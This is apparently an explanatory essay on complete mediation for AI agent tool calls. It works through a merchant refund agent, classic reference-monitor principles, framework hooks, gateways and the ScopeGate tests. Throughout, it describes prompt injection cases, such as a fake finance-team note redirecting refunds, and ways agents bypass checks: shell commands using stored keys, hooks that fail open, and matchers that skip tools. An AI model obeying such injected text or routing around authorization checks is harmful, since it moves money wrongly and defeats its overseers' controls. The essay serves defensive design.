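# Complete mediation for AI agent actions when authorization checks are optional library calls

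## What complete mediation requires of a system that lets a model act

Complete mediation is a principle of computer security that requires a system to check every access to every protected object for authority and leave no path around the check. It dates from the 1970s, when engineers were working out how people who did not trust one another could share a computer. The principle now also applies to AI agents, in which a language model picks actions, such as answering an email or paying out money, and ordinary software carries them out. That software, called the agent framework or harness, turns the model's output into tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. It then runs the calls and returns the results to the model.

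In many frameworks, authorization checks are opt-in, so a tool call is checked only if the application's developer added a call to the check or switched it on. Complete mediation allows no exceptions, and whether such a system can satisfy it depends on the route a tool call takes from the model to the outside world.

### The path of a tool call

In this example, a merchant's support agent reads and answers customers' emails. Its refund tool instructs the merchant's payment company to send a given amount to a given account. Its shell tool runs commands on the merchant's machine; a developer added it so that the agent could search log files. The agent also uses a tool server for order records. Tool servers are separate programs that offer tools to agents, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This one runs on the same machine as a child process of the agent framework.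 The merchant's policy allows refunds of at most $200, and only to accounts the merchant has verified. The example adapts a mock merchant backend from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of three agent toolkits.

Before the first call the framework gives the model a menu. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), the client requests a list, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema, which sets out what arguments the tool takes and of what type. Suppose the model now reads a complaint about a broken kettle and emits a request for the refund tool, with an amount of 45 and an account number. The request then goes through these steps:

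1. A parser turns the model's output into a tool name and a set of arguments.
2. The dispatcher, the part of the framework that runs tools, looks the name up in its table. An unknown name produces an error.
3. The framework compares the arguments with the schema. The amount must be a number and the account a string.
4. The framework runs the function. If the tool belongs to a server, the framework sends the name and arguments there, and the server runs it.
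5. The function opens a connection to the payment company, presents the merchant's key, and the money moves.

A check could go between validation and execution, when the arguments are complete and nothing has happened yet. It could also go in the opening lines of the refund function or, for a tool on a server, on the connection or inside the server. Later, the function must make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a connection, and the kernel can block that call. Once the payment company has the instruction, the merchant's own software can only record it.

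Neither name lookup nor schema validation checks the merchant's policy, though both are easy to mistake for authorization because they reject some calls. As Mellafe Zuvic points out, a thief's account number is a well-formed string, so it can pass schema validation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places the authorization decision at the moment a tool is invoked. The person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A broad credential issued at start-up determines what the program can reach, but not whether a particular refund to a particular customer is within the authority anyone delegated.

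### Why the model counts as an untrusted requester

The support agent's job is to read text from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in such material to change what the agent does. David C explains why it is hard to remove in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data, and programmers can stop this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

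Crude attacks order the model to ignore its instructions, but the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). For the merchant, such an attack might be a polite note from "the finance team" about a change of refund account, with no odd phrase for a filter to catch.

How often this works varies widely by model. In a sandbox test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic gave each one injections that presented the unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and the fifteen flagships in 19%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its model Opus 5, which show no successful attacks in 129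 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after fifteen attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the previous version. A 2% failure rate is still high for a payment system that anyone can email. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved.

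Mediation is justified as long as nobody can rule out a bad tool call, even if models are hard to fool. The same reasoning covers a model that someone has tampered with during training, since the tampering would take effect through the same tool call.

A bad request causes a loss when the program that carries it out has the authority to do the damage. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user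 who ran it, and had no way to indicate which it was exercising. The compiler's code had been correct until somebody added the licence.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the confused deputy problem for agents. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. A confused deputy occurs when an action touches a target for which (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. This definition assumes a known user who requests something they aren't permitted to do, such as a customer who wants a refund sent to an unverified account. Surapani and colleagues extend the idea to injected text, whose author has no authority of their own and uses that of the legitimate user.

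Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate, explicit token for each file it may write. David C doubts that a similar fix will work for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The agent must also be unable to change the data the policy relies on. If it could add entries to the list of verified accounts, an email containing injected instructions could make the agent add the thief's account and then pay it.

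### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for such a safeguard comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The main threat in the report is a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and can write programs. A model that has read a hostile email is in much the same position, because it has deliberately been given access to the system and it composes requests.

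Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter a check can defeat it. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

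Anderson's reasoning on "always invoked" matters most for agents. He argued that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An exemption therefore enlarges what later writers call the trusted computing base, all the code and configuration that must be correct for the policy to hold. If the merchant's shell tool runs without a check, every command the shell can reach becomes part of that base.

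He applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs had to go through the supervisor to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware's check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

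Anderson wrote that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Commercial designers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls protected against accidents. Later additions were ad hoc, and nobody could determine whether every part of the system that needed a control had one. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), also by Anderson, describes large software packages that some Air Force users had written to stand between applications and the operating system. These gave a degree of security among well-meaning users but seemed to offer little against a hostile programmer. Testers had also broken into systems with "added on" security, mostly because those systems could not isolate a malicious user.

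This evidence concerns the operating systems of 1972 and users who could program them. Anderson accepted that an easier case, a database query system on ordinary hardware, could be secure if its mechanism checked every reference to the data, its users could only run queries, and trustworthy people had built both it and the software beneath it. An agent whose only tool issues refunds is close to that easier case. Adding the shell tool makes it the hard case, because the model can then run any program it writes.

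### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience of this kind in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also wrote that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering earlier decisions.

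Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless specified conditions are met. This makes mistakes easier to discover. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block a legitimate request, and someone soon complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that allows whatever it doesn't explicitly refuse tends to let something through, which ordinary use may never reveal. An opt-in check allows actions by default, so if the merchant's developer forgets to call it, honest refunds go through exactly as before.

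Economy of mechanism, the demand for a small and simple design, rests on a similar observation, that ordinary users do not try improper paths. Someone therefore has to find those paths by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little code.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should establish that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. They also described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. This picture is useful for agents because an authorization library supplies only a guard, and another part of the system has to supply the wall.

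### Deciding, enforcing and gating

The guard has two parts: a decision point, which allows or denies each proposed action, and an enforcement point, which holds the action until the decision arrives and blocks it if denied. A monitor that reacts after an action has run does not provide mediation. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for software engineering agents, defines mediation as intercepting a system call before the kernel executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect.

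A system can be strong at enforcing decisions but weak at making them, or the reverse. In *AgentBouncer*, enforcement sits low in the operating system, while a language model makes the decisions. Mellafe Zuvic built the reverse, a small deterministic decision function called ScopeGate with no model in it, which a merchant could install in the application, in a local proxy or in a central gateway. In an early version, an amount of NaN ("not a number") passed a naive comparison with the refund ceiling. Testing the function exposed this fault in the decision, but testing it alone would not expose a refund that never reached it. Mellafe Zuvic writes that placement makes no difference as long as all calls with side effects pass through the enforcement point.

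The timing of the decision also matters. Capability gating settles in advance which tools an agent has. The Model Context Protocol allows this by letting a server list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. Per-call authorization decides whether to allow a specific call, given its arguments, the user and the task. Gating could take the shell tool away from the support agent, which would help a good deal, but it could not distinguish a $45 refund to a verified customer from a $4,500 refund to a stranger, because both use the same tool. Mellafe Zuvic and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently concluded that two popular frameworks, LangChain and LangGraph, provide only gating by default.

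### Why a correct check is not enough

An authorization check is correct if it allows a call exactly when the policy permits that call. It is always invoked if every path by which the model's output can lead to a protected effect passes through the check before the effect occurs. A developer can test whether the check is correct by feeding calls to it, but studying the check doesn't reveal which paths exist or whether they all pass through it. A new tool can add a path that avoids the check without any change to the check itself, much as the Tymshare compiler became unsafe without a change to its code.

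Suppose the merchant's developer writes a flawless check at the top of the refund function. The model can still cause a refund without calling that function. An email with injected instructions could lead it to run a shell command that contacts the payment company directly, using the key stored on the machine. Or the model could ask the order server to cancel an order, and the server, which has its own payment key, would return the money to whatever account the order record contains. A network checkpoint in front of remote tool servers would also miss the cancellation request, because the order server is local. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* specification, the framework starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output rather than the network.

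*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a method for measuring such gaps, lists fifteen paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. Even specialists can miscount such paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the check for agents' tool calls in an operating system's kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths were mediated. It withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated.

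Opt-in checks can still meet this requirement. If the merchant's agent had only the refund tool, one call to a correct check would cover every path. But this depends on facts about the whole application, which someone has to establish again whenever a colleague adds a tool. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and isolation removes the other ways.

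### Four places for the check

Engineers have proposed four homes for the check:

- The application developer's own code, such as the refund function or the service behind it.
- The framework's dispatcher, or a gateway, which is a separate process that routes requests to tool servers and checks them on the way.
- The running program itself, where a compiler, a rewriting tool or an interpreter inserts the checks automatically. The technical name is an inlined reference monitor.
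- The operating system, which can confine the agent's processes in a sandbox that limits the files, programs and network they can reach.

Their advocates disagree about how often competent developers leave out a check that they have to remember. They also disagree about the information available to a monitor. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the system boundary, covers every channel its isolation layer exposes, whereas a monitor at the dispatcher covers only the actions an agent declares. However, a monitor at the system boundary often has to approximate where a request came from and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. In the merchant's case, the operating system might detect an encrypted connection to the payment company but not the amount. Advocates also disagree about whether an approval still applies to the action that eventually runs, and whether anyone can protect and verify the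 monitor once an agent with a shell is running on the same machine.

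## The case for leaving authorization to the application developer

Agent framework builders have a good reason to leave authorization to the developer, because they lack facts that only the application has. When the merchant's agent requests a refund on invoice 1043, the dispatcher has a tool name, an invoice number and an amount. Checking whether the invoice belongs to the customer who wrote in requires the merchant's database, which the framework's builders have never seen.

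In Google's Agent Development Kit, a developer can register a callback, a function that the framework runs before each tool call and that can block it. In *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, a guide to the kit, Google warns that a callback may not work for every tool, because the information it needs may not be "directly visible in the parameters".

LangChain's *Security Policy* likewise makes developers responsible for permissions. They should grant only the permissions the application needs and assume that a model may use its credentials "in any way allowed by the permissions they are assigned". If a database password permits deletion, they should expect the model to delete data. An earlier LangChain policy excluded tools from the project's bug bounties and held developers "responsible for the security of their tools". Even *Delegation Without Trust*, which criticizes the defaults of LangGraph,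 CrewAI and AutoGen, accepts that nobody presents these frameworks as authorization systems.

A framework could still impose a policy, but that policy would apply to many unrelated applications. A $200 limit on refunds suits a shop that sells kettles but would stop an airline from refunding most of its tickets, and a limit high enough for the airline would hardly protect the shop. Requiring a login for every call would hinder services that have nothing to protect. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026), a guide to authorization in the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of Context7, whose tool servers provide read-only documentation and don't verify the client. Such servers are a minority, since most let the client take action.

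Those who hold this view also expect the service behind the tool to check authorization itself. A service that already handles requests from browsers and scripts cannot assume that every caller has checked its own request. Stack Overflow advises reusing whatever protected the data before the tool server was added.

### The end-to-end argument

This position rests on a principle from network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends of the communication. A lower layer of the system can offer a partial version, which may improve performance, but the application still has to perform the function itself.

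The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk can return bad data, a program can make a mistake while copying, the network can damage a packet, and either computer can crash. A network that guarantees perfect delivery prevents only the packet damage. The file transfer program therefore has to read the finished copy back from B's disk, compute a checksum, compare it with the original's, and try again if they differ. With that check in place, the network's guarantee only reduces how often the program has to retry.

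On this view, a check in the dispatcher resembles the network's guarantee. Refund requests may reach the merchant's payment system from the agent's refund tool, the shell, the website and the staff, but only those from the refund tool pass through the dispatcher. The payment system has to check them all, and if it does, a second check in the dispatcher does little more than prevent a wasted request.

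Saltzer and colleagues gave two further reasons against putting a function in a lower layer. Applications that don't need the function still bear its overhead, and the lower layer may have less information than the layers above it. They also cited Lampson's proposal for an operating system in which an application could replace any routine with its own version. An opt-in hook is similar in that the framework provides the place for a check and the application supplies the rule.

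"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT that can support either side. Gateways between local networks used a checksum to protect each packet on each hop, and application programmers who knew this assumed that the network was reliable. Then one gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where the checksum gave no protection. Over time it corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. An advocate of opt-in checks can argue that the partial check in the network gave the programmers false confidence. But the programmers had also left out the check at the ends. Under the end-to-end argument, the complete check belongs at the ends, but nothing ensures that anyone will write it, and how often developers forget is an empirical question.

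The argument also assumes that the ends work toward the right outcome, as both halves of a file transfer program do. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors stresses trust as a criterion for where to put a function. Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warned that the ends must be identified carefully. They also left the network a role in security, because encrypting all traffic automatically could stop a "misbehaving user or application program" from deliberately leaking data. They distinguished this encryption from checking a user's access rights and thought that neither could fully replace the other.

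An agent that has read a hostile email is a misbehaving program in this sense, so it makes a poor end point. The person who asked for the action and the service that owns the money are better candidates. The end-to-end argument therefore strongly supports a check in the service, but gives much weaker support to a check in the agent's own program, which may share a machine with a shell that the model controls.

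### Why authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Among implementations that support it, those that communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, "SHOULD conform to this specification". Those that use standard input and output "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment", meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. In standards language, an implementer with a good reason may depart from a SHOULD, but not from a MUST.

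The specification gives no reason for making authorization "OPTIONAL", but in a tutorial, the Model Context Protocol project strongly recommends it for servers that handle a user's emails or documents, need a record of who did what, or require the user's consent. None of these reasons applies to a server of public documentation.

The tutorial also distinguishes between local and remote servers. The specification builds on OAuth, a web standard through which a user grants a program limited access to an account. OAuth suits a remote server, where the client has to establish that the user is allowed access. A local server runs on the user's own machine and can obtain credentials in other ways, such as from its environment. Stack Overflow compares this with piping a request to the command-line program curl, where the user is usually authenticated implicitly. The client has started the local server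 as its own subprocess, so no unknown party is connected to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends standard input and output for local servers for that reason.

This identifies the program that is calling, but not the person it is acting for. On a programmer's laptop, knowing the program is usually enough to know the person. But the merchant's order server starts once, reads one payment key from its environment, and then serves every customer who sends an email.

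If a remote server adopts the specification, the client must attach a token to every request, and the server must verify that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions, and a server can require different scopes for different arguments. The tutorial advises developers to split scopes by tool where possible and to verify them for each tool. But a scope called "refunds" doesn't identify who owns invoice 1043, so the server has to look that up.

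The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires both local and remote servers to "implement proper access controls", but leaves the server's developer to define "proper". It does give one useful example. Some servers give the model an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, to present on later calls. The guidance calls this "a name, not a capability". Having the number doesn't prove that the caller has authority over the basket, so the server should check that authority on every call.

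The Model Context Protocol's overview acknowledges that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asks implementors to build authorization into their applications. Microsoft objected to this arrangement in April 2026, when it introduced a toolkit for policing tool calls. The protocol has no built-in step that evaluates a policy before a call runs, and in Microsoft's view mature systems protect sensitive resources with central checks and don't rely on applications to "do the right thing". This is a strong objection when nobody has written the server's check. If the server already has one, a central check adds less, and it would need the merchant's invoice records to make the same decision.

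### The refund with a user's credential and with a shared key

Suppose the merchant rebuilds the support desk around this principle. A customer signs in before she complains, and the agent receives a token that names her and expires within minutes. All refunds go through a refund service on a separate machine, the only one with the payment company's key. The service verifies the token, confirms that she owns the invoice, and applies the merchant's $200 ceiling and list of verified accounts.

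If the framework had no authorization checks, an injected instruction to refund somebody else's invoice would still fail at the refund service. It would fail even if the model used the shell instead of the refund tool, because the model can compose any request but can attach only the user's token. The missing checks therefore do no harm for this service. Checking at the service also helps meet Anderson's requirement for a tamper-proof mechanism, since the agent's shell cannot rewrite code on a machine it has no access to.

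The protection depends on keeping other credentials away from the agent. If one process serves fifty customers at once, the shell may be able to read all fifty customers' tokens. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and a separate process for each customer would limit it further.

The order server needs similar treatment, because cancelling an order also returns money. It should give up its payment key and have the refund service act for the customer. The protocol forbids the order server from forwarding her token. A service that receives a forwarded token may wrongly treat it as already validated, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. Stack Overflow recommends token exchange instead. The order server sends her token to the authorization server and names the destination service, and the authorization server issues a new token that identifies the client, the order server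 and the destination. The refund service can then base its decision on all three.

In the merchant's original set-up, by contrast, the agent presents the same key for every customer, so the payment company sees an authorized caller and cannot tell a good refund from a bad one. Moving the key to a refund service helps only partly if the agent still identifies itself with one shared credential. The service could enforce the ceiling and the list of verified accounts, which are the same for every customer, but it could not determine whether a $150 refund to a verified account answers that customer's own complaint or an email from someone claiming another person's purchase.

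In its guide, Google accepts a shared identity for agents whose users all have the same level of access. This approach is simple, and a read-only credential blocks every write regardless of the model's output. Google considers a shared identity insufficient on its own when users' rights differ. Every action also appears in the logs as the agent's, so the developer has to record separately which user requested it. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* addresses this by giving each agent its own identity, managing tokens that users delegate to it, and logging both the agent and the user.

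*Delegation Without Trust* simulates what a compromised sub-agent could reach. In an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with a broad shared credential could reach all of them in each of 2,000 random scenarios, because the credential was set up to allow every action. With tokens narrowed to its task, it could reach 1.5 on average. The more useful result is that this average did not depend on the size of the environment.

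User credentials also have limits. An email does not come with a token, so the merchant would have to make customers sign in, which changes the product. And if the signed-in user is a support employee who may refund any customer up to $200, an injected email can still cause the agent to issue a refund the employee never intended. The refund service would accept the request because the token is valid and the action is permitted. Google makes the related point that OAuth scopes are often broader than the agent's task requires.

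### When this position satisfies complete mediation

A framework with opt-in checks can still have complete mediation if every protected effect passes through a service that checks it. To establish this, the merchant has to trace where the credentials can be used rather than review the tools. A single payment key left in the order server's environment, or in an old configuration file that the shell can read, could let the agent bypass the refund service.

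The user's identity must also reach that service in a form the model cannot alter. If the refund tool takes a customer number as an argument, the model fills it in, and an injected email can supply a different number. Google's guide distinguishes the arguments set by the model from a tool context set by the developer's code, and recommends checking the arguments against the context. Its sample code shows how easily a handwritten check can go wrong. The sample database tool consults a list of permitted tables. If a developer supplies a policy but leaves out the list, the Python version refuses any query that touches a table, but the Go version skips the check and may run the query.

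Finally, the agent must not be able to do anything that matters on its own machine. The merchant's shell tool can delete the log files it was meant to search without sending a request to any refund service. Local tool servers pose the same problem because they run with the client's privileges, and the protocol's own guidance is to sandbox them. The merchant could meet this condition by removing the shell and moving the order server to another machine. A coding agent cannot meet it, because its job is to edit files and run commands on its own machine, and most of those actions don't go through a service that could check them.

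## The case for intercepting every tool call in the framework or a gateway

A coding agent's file edits and shell commands start as tool calls, which the framework's dispatcher runs. Supporters of central interception want a single enforcement point on that path. It would cover every tool the dispatcher runs, including tools that developers add later without considering authorization.

A check at the dispatcher would help the merchant when a colleague adds a tool that issues store vouchers. If every tool contains its own check, the colleague has to remember to write one. With the check at the dispatcher, the voucher tool is covered with no extra work, and so are tools from an outside supplier whose code the merchant can't edit. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* similarly argues that filters at the boundary of the model miss the data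 an agent exchanges with its tools, and that a hook can inspect that data without any change to the tools.

A hook is a function that the framework calls before or after an event such as a tool call, and middleware is a chain of hooks. The alternative to a hook is a gateway, which can sit between the agent and either its tools or its model.

### Hooks and middleware in current frameworks

Frameworks differ in which calls a hook covers, whether it can refuse a call, and what happens when the hook itself fails. The last difference matters because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. For example, a check that looks up an account number in a set may raise an error if the model supplies a list instead of a string. If the framework then runs the call anyway, an attacker can bypass the check by getting the model to supply a list.

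LangChain's hook for intercepting tool calls is `wrap_tool_call`. According to *Custom middleware*, it runs around each tool call and receives the request and a handler, the function that runs the tool. The hook can call the handler once, several times or not at all, so it can refuse a refund by returning a message instead of calling the handler. The developer enables the hook by adding it to a list when creating the agent. The wrapper defaults to `None`, according to *ToolNode*, LangChain's reference page for the dispatcher.

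If a LangChain hook raises an error before it calls the handler, the tool doesn't run. The error also stops the agent unless the developer has configured the dispatcher to handle errors, according to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*. A hook with no asynchronous version raises an error when the agent runs asynchronously, according to Supermodel's listing of LangChain's source code, so the tool doesn't run in that case either. But LangChain's general advice on middleware is "don't let middleware errors crash the agent", which is sensible for a logging hook. If a developer applies this advice to an authorization hook by catching the error and calling the handler anyway, the tool runs even though the check failed.

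The authorization hook is also safer last in the middleware list, where it checks the arguments the tool will actually receive on every attempt. LangChain recommends putting critical middleware first, where it wraps all the others. But if the authorization hook comes first, a later hook could change the amount of a refund after the check, or retry the refund several times on one approval.

OpenAI's Agents SDK has separate mechanisms for observing tool calls and refusing them. OpenAI's *Lifecycle* describes a hook called `on_tool_start`, which a developer can set once for a whole run and which the SDK calls immediately before any local tool. The hook returns nothing, so it has no documented way to refuse a call. A tool guardrail can refuse one, but the developer has to attach it to each tool separately, and it covers only functions that the developer has written as tools. According to OpenAI's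 *Guardrails*, it doesn't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, the SDK's built-in shell, computer-use and patching tools, or handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The merchant could therefore put a guardrail on the refund tool but not on the built-in shell.

Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, documentation for a commercial product that plugs into these guardrails, warns developers not to raise an exception inside a Python guardrail, because the exception either halts the whole run or is swallowed by the SDK's default error handler. Arcjet's product instead returns an explicit rejection, even, by default, when it can't evaluate the policy.

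OpenAI's approval feature covers more than the guardrails do. When a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses until the application approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool that cancels orders, and also recommends approval for shell commands and sensitive calls to tool servers. The decision can come from a person or a policy, so the merchant's code could apply the refund rules then. OpenAI tells developers to refuse the action if the reviewer is unavailable. It also recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is closer to the developer-side position than to central interception.

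In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a `PreToolUse` hook can allow a tool call, deny it, ask the user, defer the decision or change the call's arguments. A developer can limit the hook to certain tools with a matcher, which is a pattern of tool names. One of Anthropic's examples blocks changes to `.env` files, which usually hold passwords and keys, and its matcher selects the Write and Edit tools. The hook wouldn't run for a shell command that overwrites the same file, because the matcher doesn't cover the shell tool.

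Some software built around such hooks fails open, meaning it allows the action when the check breaks. *claude-cli-sdk 0.5.1*, an unofficial Rust client for Claude documented on Docs.rs, treats a failing hook as permission so that a faulty hook "never permanently blocks a session". When a hook raises an error in Calute, a small agent framework, Calute logs it and skips to the next hook. This behavior keeps an agent running when a minor extension breaks, but it is wrong for an authorization check.

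The callbacks in Google's Agent Development Kit are hooks of the same kind, and Microsoft's Agent Framework has middleware. *Exception Handling*, a page of the Microsoft framework's documentation, gives a C# example that wraps an entire agent run and returns a fallback reply if anything fails. Some tools may already have acted by the time the error occurs, so an authorization check has to wrap each individual tool call.

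### Gateways

A hook runs in the same process as the agent and depends on each application's developer. A central security team can own a gateway and change the policy for every agent without touching the agents' code. SecurityBrief US reports that Google wants all agent interactions to pass through a gateway. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy attaches rules to Amazon's own gateway for agent tools. The rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that denies any request that no rule permits. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also adds a policy decision before a tool call runs.

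A gateway's coverage depends on where it is placed. One in front of remote tool servers would miss calls to the merchant's local order server, but Google's Agent Gateway also sits between the agent and its model. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of the service, the gateway intercepts the model's reply, sends the proposed tool call for a decision, and removes a forbidden call before the reply reaches the agent. The framework never receives the forbidden call, so this works for both local and remote tools. Google Cloud says the gateway also enforces conventional permissions, such as which tool servers an agent may contact.

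*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines interception inside the agent's process with a separate gateway. A developer adds one line to a program, and AEGIS patches whichever of 14 supported frameworks it detects. When the model requests a tool, the patched code suspends execution and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies any policies the operator has written. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

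In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that its designers had assembled from documented techniques. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all six of them database queries containing an "OR" that resembled an attack. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1,000 to 30,000 milliseconds to respond, so delay is a weak argument against central interception. The attack results are harder to generalize because its detection patterns and the test attacks both came from known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. Scanning for suspicious text also doesn't check whether an action is authorized. A request to refund $4,500 to a stranger contains no suspicious text, so only a policy written for refunds would catch it. AEGIS also offers no defence against tool or API calls made outside the patched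 client.

### ScopeGate's decision procedure

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate shows what a policy written for refunds involves. The function receives the proposed tool call, a trusted context supplied by the application, and the operator's policy. For the merchant, the policy would list the refund tool, the set of verified accounts, the $200 ceiling and a requirement for an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment company recognize a repeated request and pay only once. ScopeGate then works through these steps:

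1. Scope: if the policy has no entry for the tool's name, ScopeGate denies the call. This also stops misspelled variants of a permitted name.
2. Authorization: for each argument that the policy restricts, the value must belong to the allowed set.
3. Money: if the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number *a* with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the tool has side effects and the policy requires a key, the trusted context must contain one. The model cannot supply it.
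5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every earlier step, and it treats any error along the way as a denial.

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has a verified account, and the model requests a $45 refund to it. ScopeGate allows the call because the refund tool is in the policy, the account is in the verified set, 45 is between 0 and 200, and the application has supplied a key. Later the model reads a note from "the finance team" about a change of refund account and requests $45 for the new account. The tool is in the policy, but the new account isn't in the verified set, which the note had no way to change. ScopeGate therefore denies the call at the second step, without checking the amount, and the refund function never runs.

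To protect the set, Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. As a result, if a customer verifies a new account partway through a conversation, the agent can't pay it until a new one begins.

The procedure would also allow some refunds that the merchant wouldn't want. A refund of $150 to a verified customer who never bought anything would pass every step, because ScopeGate doesn't check the merchant's invoices. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of $190 would pass if each had its own key. ScopeGate checks only that a key exists, so the payment company has to recognize repeats. The merchant could add an invoice lookup, but the central check would then need the application's data, as supporters of developer-side checks predict.

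### What the ScopeGate tests measured

Mellafe Zuvic built real LangChain tools on a mock merchant system and sent them a fixed request to change the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatcher carried out the change. The ScopeGate function denied the same request at the authorization step, and the tool didn't run.

A second test used 48 hand-written attempts to bypass the rules. They included changes of case, invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, arguments of the wrong type, altered tool names, odd amounts and missing keys. The final version of ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a third test, Mellafe Zuvic had the language model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why ScopeGate denied each request. The model made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate denied them all. Of the other rounds, nine produced malformed output and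 two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

The 48 attempts also exposed the NaN bug in the early version. Any size comparison with NaN, a special value that computers use for undefined results, is false. A rule that denies a refund when the amount is greater than 200 therefore lets NaN through. The corrected rule requires the amount to be between 0 and 200, and because that comparison is also false for NaN, ScopeGate now denies it. The two rules treat every ordinary amount the same way, but the corrected one follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, so it also denies a value the programmer hadn't thought of.

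These tests are good evidence that the function makes the decisions its author intended, though one person wrote the function, the policy and the 48 attempts. They are much weaker evidence of how often ScopeGate would block legitimate work, because the main benign test had only ten calls. ScopeGate denied none of them, but if they were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a false-denial rate of about 26%. Mellafe Zuvic also ran the evaluation with ScopeGate inside the application, so the gateway version remains untested.

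### Fixed rules and judge models

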